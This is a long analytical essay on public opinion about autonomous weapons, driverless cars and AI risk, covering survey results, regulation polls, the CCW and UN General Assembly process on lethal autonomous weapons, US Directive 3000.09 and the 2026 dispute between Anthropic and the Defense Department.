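Direct experience may do more. In the Pew survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of those who had not. But people who were already comfortable are more likely to have taken a ride, so the difference overstates the effect of riding. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026) found that, in 17 countries, experience of driver-assistance systems had only a small direct link with the intention to use partly automated cars. Believing that the cars would be useful and enjoyable mattered more. Civilians cannot try out an autonomous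 weapon in the same way.

### Why a car may be easier to accept than a weapon

In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the philosopher Dombrovszki (2021) argues that people who welcome driverless cars but reject autonomous weapons apply a double standard. Both machines can malfunction or be hacked, and both can kill someone when it is unclear who is responsible. He notes that cars pose these risks on city streets, while weapons would operate in war zones. He also doubts that recognising a fighter is harder than driving through a city where people break the rules and police officers direct traffic by hand. He thinks people tolerate the risks of driverless cars because they look forward to the benefits, but overlook the benefits of autonomous weapons to an army.

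He is describing philosophers, and the public is less enthusiastic about driverless cars. Most Americans would not be comfortable riding in one, and in Bigman and Gray's studies the gap between human and machine was wider for driving than for the drone strike. But the driving question described the program as making life-and-death decisions, which people seldom consider when they think about a taxi ride. The result suggests that aversion to machines that decide who dies extends beyond weapons, and that people don't usually feel it toward cars because they don't think of cars as making such decisions.

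Killing is often a weapon's purpose, so an autonomous weapon that never failed would still kill the people it was meant to kill, whereas a driverless car that never failed would kill almost nobody. An error record similar to a human's would therefore address everything that worries people about the car, but only part of what worries them about the weapon.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for an objection that would apply to autonomous weapons alone. They imagined a sociopath who joins the army, obeys every law of war and kills without caring about his enemies' suffering. They argued that anyone troubled by such a soldier should be troubled by an autonomous weapon, since it can't act for moral reasons either. Dombrovszki replies that a car may also have to choose between lives, for instance when it can't avoid hitting someone. Such dilemmas are rare in driving, however,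 and people are inconsistent about them. A 2016 study that Bigman and Gray cite found that people wanted driverless cars to save as many lives as possible unless they were the driver.

Self-interest could explain some of the caution about cars. In the JD Power survey, 54% had high trust in a self-driving car to collect food, but only 31% trusted it to carry children. People were fairly comfortable with self-driving trucks that carry goods, but only 16% were comfortable sharing the road with one. If Americans cared mainly about protecting themselves and their families, they should object less to autonomous weapons used in distant countries than to cars on their own street. Many object to the weapons anyway, which suggests that they also have moral concern for strangers, although some may fear that the weapons will one day reach them.

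People also seem readier to accept driverless cars if they are regulated. ITS Digest's *Americans Concerned About Sharing Roadways with Driverless Cars* describes a poll by Advocates, a road safety group, in which more than four in five adults were concerned about driverless cars, but 64% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. The group campaigns for such requirements, and the question did not specify how strict they would be. Still, the result fits the idea that most objections to driverless cars are conditional.

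No experiment described here compares the same people's views of a car and a weapon with the same error rate. Chan and Kurtis plan to compare weapons with AI judges, but not with cars. A fair comparison would also have to separate the effect of the machine's purpose from that of its military setting, perhaps by adding a weapon that only shoots down missiles. If people accepted that weapon as readily as the car, their objection would be to machines built to kill people rather than to military machines in general.

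## Polls on AI in general and the rules people say they want

Most Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But when pollsters ask about that danger alongside others, more people worry about misinformation, privacy, the economy or people misusing AI. Similarly, many drivers worried about hacked cars, but few ranked hacking as their top concern. Americans also support nearly every rule for AI that pollsters suggest, so it is hard to tell from their support for a rule which danger they have in mind.

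### Being concerned and putting it first

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, reports that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Some may be concerned because they think extinction is likely, and others because it would be terrible even though they think it very unlikely. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the combined 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. That may be true, but "could potentially" covers even a tiny risk.

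The figure also depends on the wording and the method. In June 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 43% of Americans were concerned about AI "causing the end of the human race", up from 37% three months earlier. Concern may have kept rising until Quinnipiac's poll, but causing the end of humanity is also a stronger claim than threatening its survival. YouGov also draws its respondents from a panel that anyone can join, a method Roser excludes from his review because it can badly distort results. He cites one such poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Comparing answers within one poll is therefore safer than comparing levels between polls.

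In polls, people usually worry much less about extinction than about everyday harms. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, 16% were very concerned about AI ending the human race, while 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes and 50% about growing dependence on technology. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* covers technology in general, not only AI. It reports that 41% were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would end humanity, compared with 84% for misinformation, 83% for personal privacy and 76% for government surveillance.

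People can fear that AI will cause human extinction without fearing a rogue machine, because a terrorist could also threaten human survival by using AI to design a virus. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Human misuse was the greater concern even though the poll came soon after public warnings about rogue agents. Still, a third of the public is far more than the handful of Americans who wrote about a robot uprising when Carpenter asked about weapons in 2013.

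*Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) also found that loss of control ranked below economic disruption. In the same research, voters worried most about whether they could trust and rely on the AI models they use, followed by job losses. By that ranking, voters worry more about ordinary failure than about machines rebelling.

Very few people rank AI among their top concerns. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and named AI. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, compared with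 about one in eighteen of everyone else. Given rounding, the two groups are hard to tell apart, so expecting AI to end humanity seems to have had almost no influence on whether people treated it as a political priority.

Jain's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Job losses are easier to picture. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing work and described self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night. Everyday harms also come up most when pollsters ask what AI is doing now. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation.

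In all five surveys that Roser's review compares, more Americans were negative than positive about AI, so the result does not depend on any one question. Pew found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. In an Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". The reasons are not clear from these figures. But one of the five, Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and the figure was 53% in September. Half a year of news about rogue agents apparently did not change what people expected from AI day to day.

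According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing human extinction rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. Because both groups could follow the same news about what AI can do, some of the growth probably reflects politics, such as distrust of the companies or of the government that oversees them.

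### Whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out other worries

Critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome, how likely each is within ten years, and how much it would matter.

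The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first study, people who read them also thought AI more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. The second study gave some evidence that the headlines distract from present harms, since people who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third study.

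Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This suggests that people rank extinction low mainly because they doubt it will happen. That would also explain why so many people say they are concerned about extinction in one question but choose something else in the next.

Reading five headlines in one sitting is weak exposure compared with years of news coverage. The experiments also measured only individuals' worries. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding does not settle whether talk of future catastrophe affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A legislature has limited time, so a bill about superintelligence could delay one about biased hiring software even if voters care about both.

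It is less clear which warnings would raise support for regulation. Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI policy in their second study, but the results in their article are about perceived risks. Other evidence is only correlational. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Support for regulating AI was higher among people who saw AI as a risk and among those who knew more about it, and did not vary with left–right ideology or trust in government. People who already favour regulation may be more inclined to see risks, so these correlations don't show that a frightening headline would win new supporters.

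This finding contrasts with *Beyond Killer Robots*, in which people who thought AI risky were slightly more willing to let armies use it. As with news of rivals' weapons, the explanation may be that people want their own army to keep up but also want rules that bind everyone.

### Weapons among other AI worries

The best recent comparison of public concern about autonomous weapons with concern about other uses of AI is Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026). The polling company interviewed 1,976 American adults online on February 25, 2026, during a public dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic over limits on military AI. It conducted the poll for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington technology policy think tank, and asked respondents how concerned they were about six uses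 of AI.

| Use of AI | Adults "very concerned" | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading misinformation or manipulating public opinion | 56% | 62% | 54% |
| Weapons that select and fire on targets without a human | 54% | 63% | 49% |
| Tracking people's online activity without their knowledge | 54% | 60% | 52% |
| Errors in high-stakes military situations with no human to intervene | 54% | 61% | 51% |
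| Mass surveillance of Americans by the government | 53% | 59% | 48% |
| Other nations using military AI against the United States | 53% | 55% | 55% |

Autonomous weapons tied for second place, but people were about equally worried by everything on the list. Only three points separate the top and bottom, and the margin of error is plus or minus two points. The differences between the parties are more informative, with autonomous weapons ranking first among Democrats and fifth among Republicans, who worried most about other nations' military AI. Their concern matches the experiments in which support for autonomous weapons rose when people read that other countries were building them.

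Neither the list's item on weapons nor its item on errors describes a machine that disobeys. The two items also don't separate the weapon from its mistakes very well, because the item on errors includes the condition that no human can intervene, and people answering the item on weapons may imagine whatever they fear might go wrong.

Two further answers have the same problem. Of all respondents, 79% said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and 75% said that AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. The first sounds like a principle, but the second is conditional, since "not yet" implies that AI might become reliable enough. At least 54% must have agreed with both, because the shares add up to 154%. Many of those who say "always" may therefore be thinking of today's technology. In the drone experiment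 by Rosendorf and colleagues, too, the preference for a human pilot weakened sharply when the program was safer for civilians.

Respondents also chose among policies on AI-controlled weapons. Researching but not deploying them drew 49%, developing and deploying them drew 21%, and 13% opposed any research. When Morning Consult separately asked whether the country should research such weapons to understand them and defend against enemies, 71% agreed, close to the 70% total for the two options that include research. Among Republicans, 48% said the United States must develop the weapons to stay ahead of adversaries, and 34% said they should be banned as "too dangerous and unethical". That phrase combines a conditional objection (danger) with a principled one (ethics), so the result doesn't show which persuaded the 34%.

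### The rules people prefer

Several organisations have asked Americans about particular rules. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters by a group that studies advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of adults wanted slow, heavily regulated development. Gallup ran its poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which focuses on American competitiveness in technology. The last column of the table lists the concerns each rule would most directly address.

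| Rule | Support | Poll | Concern it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies must meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development | 86% | Quinnipiac University Poll | Error, misuse and loss of control |
| The most powerful systems must have a guaranteed off switch | 86% | AI Policy Institute | Loss of control |
| Companies must not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show they can control it | 82% | AI Policy Institute | Loss of control |
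| Government should keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if that slows development | 80% | Gallup | Error, privacy and hacking |
| A human must make the final decision on lethal force | 79% | Morning Consult | Dignity, error and accountability |
| Development must pause at once until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds | Future of Life Institute | Any serious failure, including loss of control |

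Support for the five most popular rules differs by at most seven points, too little to rank them when pollsters worded their questions differently. The least popular rule is the pause, which would stop AI work, while the other five would let some of it go ahead under conditions. None of these results covers liability or incident reports, the rules that would most directly address the concern about accountability.

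The public prefers human decisions just as clearly for civilian AI, where people could also choose a ban. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI decide on its own who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. For each of these decisions, about half (45% to 54%) would not use AI at all. A rule requiring human approval would satisfy many people but be weaker than about half of Americans want.

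People who fear rogue AI do not appear to want very different rules from people who fear something else. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards. Even if the other 14%, who opposed them or had no opinion, all came from the third of Americans who worried more about autonomous agents, 58% of that group would still support the standards. If they all came from the people who worried more about human misuse, 73% of that group would. So a majority of each group must support the standards.

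People who have one of these fears also tend to have others. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical study of how survey answers depend on one another, found that people who feared AI might become uncontrollable were also more concerned about misinformation and about regulation being too weak. Someone who worries about losing control of AI will often support a rule against deepfakes too.

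Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to choose between two proposals at a time for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI's harms or to strengthen innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random, as in the conjoint experiment on nuclear and chemical weapons.

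Safety mattered most to respondents, who chose a proposal about 12 percentage points more often if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. This effect was roughly four times that of who made the rules or where they applied. It understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. In the other pairs, about six in ten picked safety, a clear majority but much smaller than the 80% or more who endorse safety rules in the American polls.

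The preference for safety was about as strong for warfare as for the workplace and policing. It was strongest among people who thought AI was risky, found its consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them personally. Of these views, unpredictability is the closest to a fear of losing control, but it also describes ordinary error, and both concerns led people to prefer safety. Respondents preferred international rules more strongly for military AI than for the other two uses. The two countries with the most advanced AI were exceptions to the general preference for international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Similarly, Fox News (2026) found American voters split 51% to 49% on whether to coordinate with other countries.

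These proposals were too general to show whether someone who fears a rogue machine would give up an accuracy test to get an off switch. A similar experiment could offer people specific rules, such as off switches, tests before release and compensation for victims, and compare the choices of people with different fears.

### Why high support can be cheap

People give up nothing by agreeing with a rule in a poll, and polls often don't offer them an alternative. When the Future of Life Institute asked about an immediate pause, nearly two-thirds were in favour. Quinnipiac gave people four options for the pace of development, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose slowing down. Timing and wording explain some of the difference, but the milder option probably attracted many people who would otherwise have supported a pause. CBS News'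 *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

Morning Consult's poll clearly shows the same effect. In it, 67% said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even against the government's wishes. When the alternative was giving the military full access for the sake of national security, 53% sided with the companies. About one in five of the original supporters seem to have withdrawn their support once they saw the opposing position.

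Gallup and Quinnipiac both told respondents that the rules might slow AI development, and at least 80% still supported them. But slower development is no sacrifice for people who already think AI is moving too quickly. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought so, while 8% thought it was moving too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A real tradeoff would involve giving up something people want for themselves, such as a cheaper product, an earlier medical treatment or a job.

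Respondents to the AP-NORC poll also endorsed several goals at once. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents did not have to say which goal they would give up if the two conflicted, for example if having a human check every decision preserved jobs but made a service too expensive to run.

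Agreement can also break down when people are asked who should enforce a rule. Fox News found that eight in ten voters preferred careful development of AI to rapid advancement. They split almost evenly over who should oversee it, with 28% naming the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. A politician can please most of these voters by promising careful development, but lawmakers have to choose a regulator.

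Wording raises support as well. The AI Policy Institute asked people to agree or disagree with statements, which inflates support if some people agree out of habit. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reduced this problem in its questions on slowing AI by including a statement against regulation. Question order can matter too. The *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey* (2025) by Demand Progress, a campaign group, first lists a question on whether AI could be used dangerously, for instance to develop biological weapons or to blackmail users. The next is whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before release, and respondents had just read two reasons to say yes.

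Many people also have few settled opinions about AI. In the Morning Consult survey, 56% had heard not much or nothing at all about the military AI dispute that prompted the survey. Eileen Yam, a survey researcher, told 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds and that around a fifth answer "not sure" to some questions. The 6% of voters in Jain's survey who named AI among their top two issues may be a better guide to how many would base their vote on AI than the 86% who want an off switch.

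Support for safety rules can be real even when it requires little of people. Large majorities back such rules in polls by organisations as different as Gallup, Fox News and the Future of Life Institute, and among both Democrats and Republicans. Support can also grow firmer. Jain reports that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two industries already most exposed to AI. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with him, feared that it would take a crisis to make the public treat AI as urgent.

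## Which limits on autonomous weapons have advanced

The limits on autonomous weapons that have advanced furthest deal mainly with error. The United States has required its armed forces to test such weapons realistically since 2012, and in September 2026 the states in the CCW agreed on a text whose drafts relied heavily on the existing law of war. A ban on weapons that target people would come closest to addressing the moral objection that opponents choose most often in polls, but in August 2026 the ICRC was still asking states to add one. Because the CCW works by consensus, a few military powers, including the United States and Russia, have blocked talks on a binding treaty.

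### How the campaign's arguments changed

Human Rights Watch began its case against autonomous weapons with harm to civilians. *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that these weapons could not follow two rules that protect civilians in war. Distinction requires an attacker to tell civilians from fighters, and proportionality forbids an attack that will probably kill too many civilians for the military advantage it brings. The report also raised accountability and the machine's lack of compassion, and Human Rights Watch developed these arguments in later reports.

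| Human Rights Watch report | Date | Argument it developed |
|---|---|---|
| *Losing Humanity* | November 2012 | The weapons could not obey the rules that protect civilians |
| *Shaking the Foundations* | May 2014 | They would violate human rights, including the right to life, and human dignity |
| *Mind the Gap* | April 2015 | Nobody would be liable for unlawful deaths |
| *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* | April 2016 | The law should require human control over the use of force |
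| *Heed the Call* | August 2018 | The weapons offend against humanity and the public conscience |

Besides the difficulty of convicting a commander, *Mind the Gap* describes how legal protections for the armed forces and their contractors would make it harder for victims' relatives to sue for damages in the United States.

The demand for "meaningful human control" came from the disarmament group Article 36 in 2013. It probably spread because governments with different worries could all support it.

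The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer thought the case for a ban still relied too heavily on harm to civilians. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), they pointed out that the argument about distinction depends on the state of the technology. If engineers one day built a weapon that recognised civilians better than soldiers do, the argument would favour using it. Rosert and Sauer recommended putting human dignity first, because a machine reduces a person to data however good its sensors are. The dignity argument also covers soldiers, whom the rule of distinction does not protect.

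Opinion research supports part of their advice. The experiment with two drones suggests that a campaign based on the weapons' errors could lose much of its support as the weapons improve. But respondents in the follow-up survey were more willing to call killing by a program unethical than to say it involved a loss of dignity. Campaigners would probably persuade more people by saying that machines should not decide who dies than by using the word "dignity".

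In *How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), Rosert and Sauer doubted that the strategy behind the bans on landmines and blinding lasers would work against autonomous weapons. The campaigns for those bans each dealt with a particular object. Photographs showed what a mine does to a child, and armies could manage without blinding lasers. Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, sometimes by changing only the software. It has few known victims, and armies expect it to be very useful.

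António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned in August 2026 that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*.

### A ban on some weapons and rules for the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. A ban on all of them would include many missile defences. The ICRC proposed a version of this approach in 2021 and repeated the proposal with the UN in August 2026. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), both organisations want to prohibit weapons whose operator cannot predict the result, and weapons that target people. An ICRC expert said that weapons that target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor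 and machine operations".

ICRC (2026) recommends restricting the autonomous weapons that remain lawful to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, which are always military objects. A civilian lorry becomes a target only while it serves a military purpose, for example by carrying ammunition, and a sensor that matches shapes can't easily detect such use. The limit would therefore prevent many of the errors people worry about, such as a strike on a bus that looks like a troop carrier.

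The CCW expert group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* would prohibit states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that no army could use without breaking the law of war. A state could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them when it no longer needed them. The law of war already forbids the use of such weapons, so the clause would mainly add duties that apply before any attack. It would not cover a weapon that kills enemy soldiers accurately, and each state would presumably judge its own weapons unless a treaty provided for inspections.

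The dispute over human control has been harder to settle. A November 2024 draft prohibited using weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes how the chair later moved this idea from the part of the text on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. The placement matters because a duty specific to these weapons looks like new law.

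In a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate says that the references to control and judgement in the final report "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 (2026) reported in October that wording on human control and protection had been dropped from the UN text. Turkey's statement shows that some references remained, but governments disagree about whether they create new obligations.

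The CCW's members addressed hacking and accountability in 2019, when they adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. One is that a state developing or buying autonomous weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and false data, and the risk that terrorists will acquire the weapons. Another is that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. A third is that policymakers should not treat the weapons as if they were people, which discourages rules based on the idea of a machine with its own aims.

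| Proposed or agreed wording | Concern it answers most directly | Position |
|---|---|---|
| No production or transfer of weapons that no army could use lawfully | Error | In the experts' draft of December 2025 |
| Human judgement and control suited to the context | Error, accountability and, in part, dignity | In successive drafts, but with a disputed meaning |
| Responsibility cannot pass to a machine | Accountability | A guiding principle since 2019 |
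| Safeguards against hacking and false data | Hacking | A guiding principle since 2019 |
| Ban on weapons with unpredictable effects | Error and loss of control | ICRC and UN proposal |
| Ban on weapons that target people | Dignity, and error about who is a lawful target | ICRC and UN proposal |

None of this wording describes a machine that ignores an order to stop. The ban on unpredictable weapons comes closest, because a weapon that might pursue its own aims would also be unpredictable. But the ICRC's concern is more ordinary. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, reports that the ICRC's statement after the November conference contrasted autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path a shooter can predict.

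### Votes in New York and a veto in Geneva

The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Each one goes to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all member states, and then to the full Assembly.

| Year | Stage | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First Committee | 164 | 5 | 8 |
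| 2023 | General Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 2024 | First Committee | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2024 | General Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 2025 | First Committee | 156 | 5 | 8 |

The 2023 committee figures come from WILPF UK's *Excellent News! First UN resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems has Passed*, the 2024 figures from Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, and the latest row from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The campaign also announced 163 votes in favour in 2026 (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

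UN General Assembly resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons have had overwhelming support since the first vote. Human Rights Watch (2024) called the 166 votes in favor in December 2024 a record, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, compared them with 152 a year earlier. But support in the First Committee fell slightly between 2023 and 2025. Some states attend one vote and miss another, so small changes are weak evidence about governments' views.

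Voting for the UN resolutions commits a state to little, because they do not prohibit anything. The 2024 resolution set up informal talks in New York, and the 2025 one called on the CCW to finish its list of possible treaty elements. Stop Killer Robots quotes the 2025 text's concerns about an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for war, and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. These are mostly dangers to relations between states, and few members of the public mention them when they explain their own opposition.

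The United States voted for the resolution in 2024 but against it in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to the presidency.

The CCW has moved more slowly. In November 2023 its members told the expert group to draw up elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether the result would be a treaty. Human Rights Watch (2024) complained that a handful of military powers had repeatedly used the consensus rule to block anything stronger. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 countries agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

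The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a United Nations committee. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story, describes the report as a first step towards possible treaty talks. In the story, the director of Stop Killer Robots accuses the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, and Lex International lists India and Israel beside them as key opponents of negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argues that the report understates the progress states had made but gives them enough to start negotiating. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems: Consensus Without Agreement?* (2026), on the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, is more doubtful about the agreed description of the weapons.

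The CCW's review conference met in Geneva in November to decide on negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting work on a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states supporting a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although JURIST describes them as "supporting or open to" one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the law of war already covers the weapons.

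On 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise under which the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of the year, had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026.

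States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did for the 1997 treaty on landmines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. They would not need the consent of the United States or Russia, but the countries most likely to build the weapons would probably not sign. Supporters might still hope that the treaty would make using the weapons shameful, even for states outside it.

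### The American approach to error

The United States has had its own rules since November 2012, when the Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it revised in January 2023. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". No one has to approve each target, because a commander can exercise judgment by choosing the weapon, the area and the time. The directive would therefore permit a weapon like the Harpy if it passed the tests.

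Those tests deal with several of the concerns that people raise about autonomous weapons:

- Developers must check the hardware and software and show that the weapon works in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. This answers the concern about error.
- The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for instructions. This limits both error and loss of control.
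- The design must make it unlikely that unauthorised people could take control. This answers the concern about hacking.
- Under the department's principles for AI, which the 2023 version incorporates, operators must be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. This would help against a rogue machine as well as a faulty one.

Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. Some weapons are exempt, such as certain supervised ones that defend bases and ships against missiles, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

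People whose objection to autonomous weapons is conditional could find much to like in the directive, which is already in force and covers error and hacking in more practical detail than the UN draft. But it sets no maximum error rate, and the public seldom sees the test results. People therefore get a general assurance, which had little effect in the aircraft-recognition experiment, rather than the kind of figures that changed people's minds in the drone experiment.

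The directive makes no concession to people who object to autonomous weapons on principle. It is also an internal policy, which the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publicly disputed who sets the limits. The department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy under which suppliers were to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

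Anthropic was willing to accept almost all military uses, but not mass surveillance of people within the United States or fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to run them and would endanger troops and civilians. He offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable.

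Amodei's objection was conditional, like the "not yet" that most Americans endorsed in that week's Morning Consult poll. Under Anthropic's reasoning, a reliable enough autonomous weapon could be acceptable, and the company did not argue that killing by machine is wrong in itself.

Pentagon officials said they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. They objected to a private company deciding how the armed forces could use a product they had bought, and argued that the law already set the limits. The two sides therefore disagreed more about whether a supplier could refuse than about whether to use such weapons immediately.

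Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. Anthropic did not give way, and that day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label that could stop defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI's published wording ruled out using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It cited Directive 3000.09, so the protection depends on what that directive requires.

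Anthropic sued in March. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different law.

Public opinion did not stop the government, and most respondents in the Morning Consult poll had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Opinion may have mattered more in the market. Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps within days, although curiosity and free publicity could explain that just as well as approval of Anthropic's position.

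### Whether leaders listen

Experiments show that public opinion can influence people in power. In *Does Public Opinion Affect the Preferences of Foreign Policy Leaders?* (2022), Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia surveyed members of the British Parliament about a military presence in the South China Sea. They told a randomly chosen group what the British public thought, which shifted those members' own preferences. In *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises* (2021), Erik Lin-Greenberg ran a similar experiment with American military officers and found that public opinion affected their advice on whether to use force.

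Both experiments concerned decisions to deploy or use force, not the choice of weapon. Politicians and officers answered on paper, without arms manufacturers lobbying them or a rival army testing a new drone. The studies are good evidence that leaders care what the public thinks, but they can't show how much public opinion counts when a weapon is expected to give a military advantage.

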